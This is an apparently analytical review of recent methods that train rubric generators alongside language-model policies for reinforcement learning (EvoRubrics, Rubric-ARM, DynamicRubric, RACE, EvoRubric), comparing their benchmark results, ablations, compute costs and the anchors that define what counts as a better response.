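Models trained with EvoRubrics outscored models trained on physicians' rubrics on a test that is itself graded with physicians' rubrics. The gap was 8.9 points for the smaller model and 3.9 for the larger one. This may be because EvoRubrics averages over about 40 criteria per response, which reduces noise. Training with EvoRubrics also preserved most of the smaller model's general abilities, while training on the physicians' rubrics damaged them.

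The result for OnlineRubrics is hard to trust. With the 4B model, the policy trained using OnlineRubrics scored a third of what it had scored before reinforcement learning, although OnlineRubrics beat human rubrics in Rezaei and colleagues' experiments. The version used as a baseline also accumulates criteria in a pool, which the published algorithm doesn't do.

The researchers ran each experiment once and used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge in both training and evaluation. The medical results therefore show that the policy meets physicians' criteria as this judge marks them, but not whether physicians would prefer the answers.

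Five ablations of the 4B experiment, which removed parts of the generator's reward, scored 29.1% to 34.5% on HealthBench-Hard. All of them beat the physicians' rubrics, including one in which the generator wasn't trained. Some of EvoRubrics' advantage therefore comes from using rubrics from the same base model, or from averaging several of them, rather than from training the generator. The paper calls discrimination the core signal but reports that removing constructiveness or diversity hurt medical performance most.

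Training with EvoRubrics took 60.5 hours for 500 steps, 78% longer than the 33.9 hours of training with the physicians' rubrics. But each EvoRubrics step covered four prompts instead of eight, so the time per prompt was about 3.6 times as long.

### Removing the physicians' rubrics

A self-contained variant of *EvoRubrics* drops alignment and measures constructiveness with the generated rubric itself. This removes the protection against irrelevant criteria. In the limewater example, adding bullet points to every response would raise the average score under the layout rubric from 0.5 to 1. The chemistry rubric's average starts at 0.6, so it can rise by at most 0.4. The layout rubric would then score higher than the chemistry rubric on both discrimination and constructiveness.

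The variant scored 34.0% on HealthBench-Hard, close to the full method's 36.6%. But it fell below the imitation-trained model on the other three tests in the table, scoring 41.7% on the medical questions, 6.55 on MT-Bench and 34.5% on FollowBench. The paper overstates this result by calling it meaningful improvement without any external supervision, since DeepSeek-V3.2 still marked every criterion and DeepSeek-R1 supplied the responses for the imitation stage.

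### The generator as a reward model

The paper also calls the trained generator a transferable reward model, but it did not use the generator to train another policy. It tested whether the rubrics helped a judge choose the better response on RubricBench. With the 4B generator, accuracy rose from 48.9% before any training to 50.7% after imitation and 51.9% after the full method, which adds reinforcement learning. With the 8B generator, it rose from 50.0% to 50.8% and then 52.4%. With 1,147 pairs, the standard error of each result is about 1.5 points, so the gains from reinforcement learning could be noise. Other judges reached 75% or more on the same benchmark with human rubrics.

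Putting the generated rubrics in a model's prompt as guidance raised its HealthBench score by 1.3 to 1.5 points, but rubrics from the self-contained variant lowered it by 1.6 points. Neither test shows what would happen if a new policy were trained against the generator and learned to exploit its weaknesses.

### Learning from preference labels

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains the rubric generator together with the judge instead of with the policy. Its method, Rubric-ARM, uses preference pairs from OpenRubrics and two copies of Qwen3-8B.

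In each round, the judge is trained first. The generator stays fixed and writes one rubric per prompt, and the judge learns to pick the preferred response using that rubric. Then the judge stays fixed while the generator is trained, getting a reward of 1 if its rubric leads the judge to the preferred response and 0 if it doesn't. A rubric about layout would often lead the judge to the wrong response and get 0. The generator sees only the prompt, so it can't tailor the criteria to the preferred response.

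Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8% on ten tests of judging, compared with 70.1% for the OpenRubrics models and 58.9% for Qwen3-8B without this training. Training the generator before the judge in each round lowered the average to 72.4%. Xu and colleagues argue that a weak judge makes the generator's reward noisy. This is plausible, but about 70% of the drop came from a single test of precise instructions.

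The experiments also show that such a judge can work with GRPO, a question OpenRubrics left open. Training with it raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average over several instruction and chat scores from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 when training with RM-R1, a reward model that reasons before choosing. The judge produces rewards by comparing each rollout with one reference response in both orders. The only possible rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, so many rollouts will tie.

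Rubric-ARM needs a large set of preference labels and two 8-billion-parameter models for grading. But it takes only 33.5 seconds for 100 prompts, compared with 105.1 seconds for the OpenRubrics models, which write longer rubrics. The generator doesn't change while the policy trains, so Rubric-ARM doesn't address saturation directly.

### Writing the rubric for the current responses

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (Tsinghua University and Tencent's WeChat, July 2026) gives the rubric generator a prompt and all eight of the policy's current responses to it. The generator writes yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 5, and a frozen model checks each response against them. Training alternates between the generator and the policy.

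A criterion met by a share $p$ of the responses has discrimination $p(1-p)$, and the generator's reward is the weighted average of this value over all criteria. Like DR Tulu's pruning rule, this reward favours criteria that divide the group evenly, regardless of which side is better, so the paper adds a reward based on ranked responses.

Each training prompt comes with seven ranked responses, which are withheld from the generator. The frozen model scores them with the new rubric, and the generator's reward is higher when the scores follow the ranking. The top two responses contribute $\ln \sigma(S_1 - S_2)$, where $S_1$ and $S_2$ are their scores in rank order and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This is −0.31 if the better response scores higher by the maximum of 1, −0.69 if they tie, and −1.31 if the worse one scores higher by 1. GRPO normalizes this reward and the discrimination reward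 separately before adding them, so neither has more influence just because its values vary more. In EvoRubrics, by contrast, the measure with the widest spread has the most influence.

As with LegalEvolver's test pairs, the rankings can't validate a criterion against a new fault that none of the ranked responses has.

The ablation suggests that the rankings contributed less than discrimination. Average accuracy on six preference benchmarks was 58.1% with both rewards, 56.9% without the rankings and 52.7% without discrimination. But ties count as errors here, so any criterion that breaks ties tends to raise accuracy, even if it breaks only half of them correctly. On AEOLLM, a benchmark of ranked lists, training raised the share of correct top choices from 17.8% to 51.2%, but a measure of the whole ranking's quality rose only from 0.894 to 0.898. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come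 from breaking ties at the top.

A trained generator's criteria can favor a correct response without checking for the error in the wrong one. In a published example, two responses estimate the angular momentum of a hurricane, and one gets it wrong by assuming a rotation speed that is far too high. The listed criteria check whether a response states its values, mentions wind speed and explains its formula, but none checks whether the rotation speed is realistic. The correct response still scores 53 points to the other's 24.

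The next table compares policies that started from Qwen3-8B. GPU hours are relative to training with a simple rule-based reward. The figure for fixed rubrics excludes the compute used to write them with a 235-billion-parameter model.

| Source of reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard 2 | WildBench | WritingBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.5 | 9.0 | 16.4 | 57.8 | – |
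| Skywork reward model, 27B | 50.6 | 15.3 | 22.3 | 60.2 | 2.2× |
| Nemotron reward model, 70B | 35.2 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 56.2 | 2.4× |
| Fixed rubrics | 58.5 | 15.7 | 25.2 | 61.6 | 2.5× |
| DynamicRubric | 67.1 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 64.3 | 3.0× |

DynamicRubric also came first when GPT-4.1 replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the benchmark judge, so its lead is less likely to be due to one judge's bias. A further round of policy training worked better with an updated generator than with the old one.

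WeChat now uses a model trained with DynamicRubric for all AI answers in its search service, which handles tens of millions of requests a day. This is a rare public case of model-written rubrics helping train a widely used product. In a randomized comparison, the model significantly increased searches, time spent and positive user actions, though WeChat doesn't disclose by how much. These measures are independent of the ranked responses, but people may also search more and stay longer when an answer doesn't settle their question.

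### Training the generator when scores stop varying

EvoRubrics and DynamicRubric train the generator on a schedule, whether or not the current rubrics still work. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) introduces RACE, which bases the timing on the rewards. A single Qwen3-8B model acts as both policy and generator, and a frozen Qwen3-1.7B judge gives each response one overall rating.

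RACE sorts the groups of eight rollouts by how informative their rewards are. If the scores differ enough, it uses the group to train the policy. If both the scores and the responses are nearly identical, it discards the group. If the scores are nearly equal but the responses differ, it treats the rubric as the problem and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring responses for training the generator. RACE switches to training the generator when scores stay high and nearly equal, and switches back to the policy when the generator stops improving.

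During generator training, RACE compares each new rubric's score gap between the two stored responses, $m_{\text{new}}$, with the old rubric's gap, $m_{\text{old}}$:

$$r = \text{clip}\left(\frac{m_{\text{new}}}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

The old rubric therefore determines which response counts as better, even though RACE stored the pair because that rubric had failed to separate the responses well. If the old scores were 0.81 and 0.80, judge noise could easily have set the order, yet a new rubric gets the full reward for widening the gap to 0.05 in the same direction and loses reward for correcting the order. If the old gap was already 0.05 or more, a new rubric gets the full reward for reproducing it, so there is no incentive to separate the responses further.

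RACE's policy averaged 73.0% on eight benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and coding. The best baseline, EvoLM, averaged 71.3%. EvoLM alternates between training the policy and training the generator in fixed blocks of 50 steps. RACE's score fell to 71.3% with fixed-length phases and to 70.8% when the policy was trained on every group. It also fell, to 71.4%, with shorter target lengths for the phases, so tuning those lengths mattered about as much as the design.

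Training the two together takes a moderate amount of compute. A policy update takes 512 judge ratings, and a rubric generator update takes 1,024. RACE made 200 generator updates alongside 500 policy updates, while EvoLM made 500 of each.

### Measuring separation without knowing the direction

Rollouts and a judge are enough to measure discrimination, but some outside evidence, or anchor, has to establish which differences make a response better.

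*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), an Alibaba method distinct from the similarly named EvoRubrics, tried to train the rubric generator with little outside evidence. A frozen copy of the starting policy rejects criteria that look wrong, and each rubric earns more reward if its scores agree with those of the other rubrics for the same prompt. The 8B policy scored 56.3 on average across five benchmarks and three training runs, compared with 53.2 when a similar but untrained generator wrote the rubrics. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not used in training, did the grading. This is fairly good evidence that training the generator helps, but agreement can't correct mistakes that the rubrics share. If most rubrics for a chemistry question rewarded bullet points, one that checked the chemistry instead would earn less reward for disagreeing. The policy's reward also includes fixed base rubrics,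 which limit how far the policy can drift.

| Method | Anchor | Evidence beyond the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| EvoRubrics | physicians' rubrics | chat and instruction benchmarks |
| Rubric-ARM | preference labels | policies' results on instruction benchmarks |
| DynamicRubric | ranked responses | behaviour of WeChat users |
| RACE | the old rubric's scores | questions with known answers |
| EvoRubric | the starting policy, agreement and base rubrics | grading by an outside model |

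The ranked responses that anchor DynamicRubric come from Nectar, a dataset made for training with AI feedback. The rankings probably reflect another model's preferences, so they may be a weaker anchor than they seem.

Accuracy on preference benchmarks is the most common test of a rubric generator, but it doesn't reliably predict how well a policy will train. Chen and colleagues measured both benchmark accuracy and policy training.

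| Source of reward | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1's rubrics | 36.6% | 71.0% |
| EvoLM | 46.0% | 71.3% |
| RACE | 49.2% | 73.0% |
| Rubric-ARM | 56.1% | 70.8% |
| Skywork reward model | 86.4% | 63.5% |

The generator trained on preference labels wrote the most accurate rubrics, as expected from its stronger anchor, but led to a slightly worse policy than RACE. The Skywork reward model was far more accurate still, but produced the worst policy. Preference benchmarks mostly contain responses from other models, so they don't test whether a reward can distinguish between the policy's own rollouts or withstand attempts to exploit it.

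The RACE policy's gains in reasoning and coding are credible because they were measured against known answers, which avoid the biases of a judge. But a developer could have used an answer key for these tasks. The gains don't show whether a rubric whose idea of "better" comes from an older rubric leads to better advice or writing.
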